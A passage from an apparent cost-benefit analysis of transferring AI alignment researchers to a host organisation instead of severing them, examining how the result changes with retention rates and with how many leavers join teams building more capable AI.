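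The result depends most on the assumption that 60% of people would stay in alignment after severance. If only 40% stayed, a successful transfer would keep five more researchers in the field, but if 80% stayed, it would keep hardly any more. Transfers are therefore worth most when alignment jobs are scarce, which is also when a host would be hardest to find. They are worth even more if many of the people who leave alignment go on to build more capable AI. If half of them did, two or three of the 12 would join those teams after severance alone, compared with one after a successful transfer.
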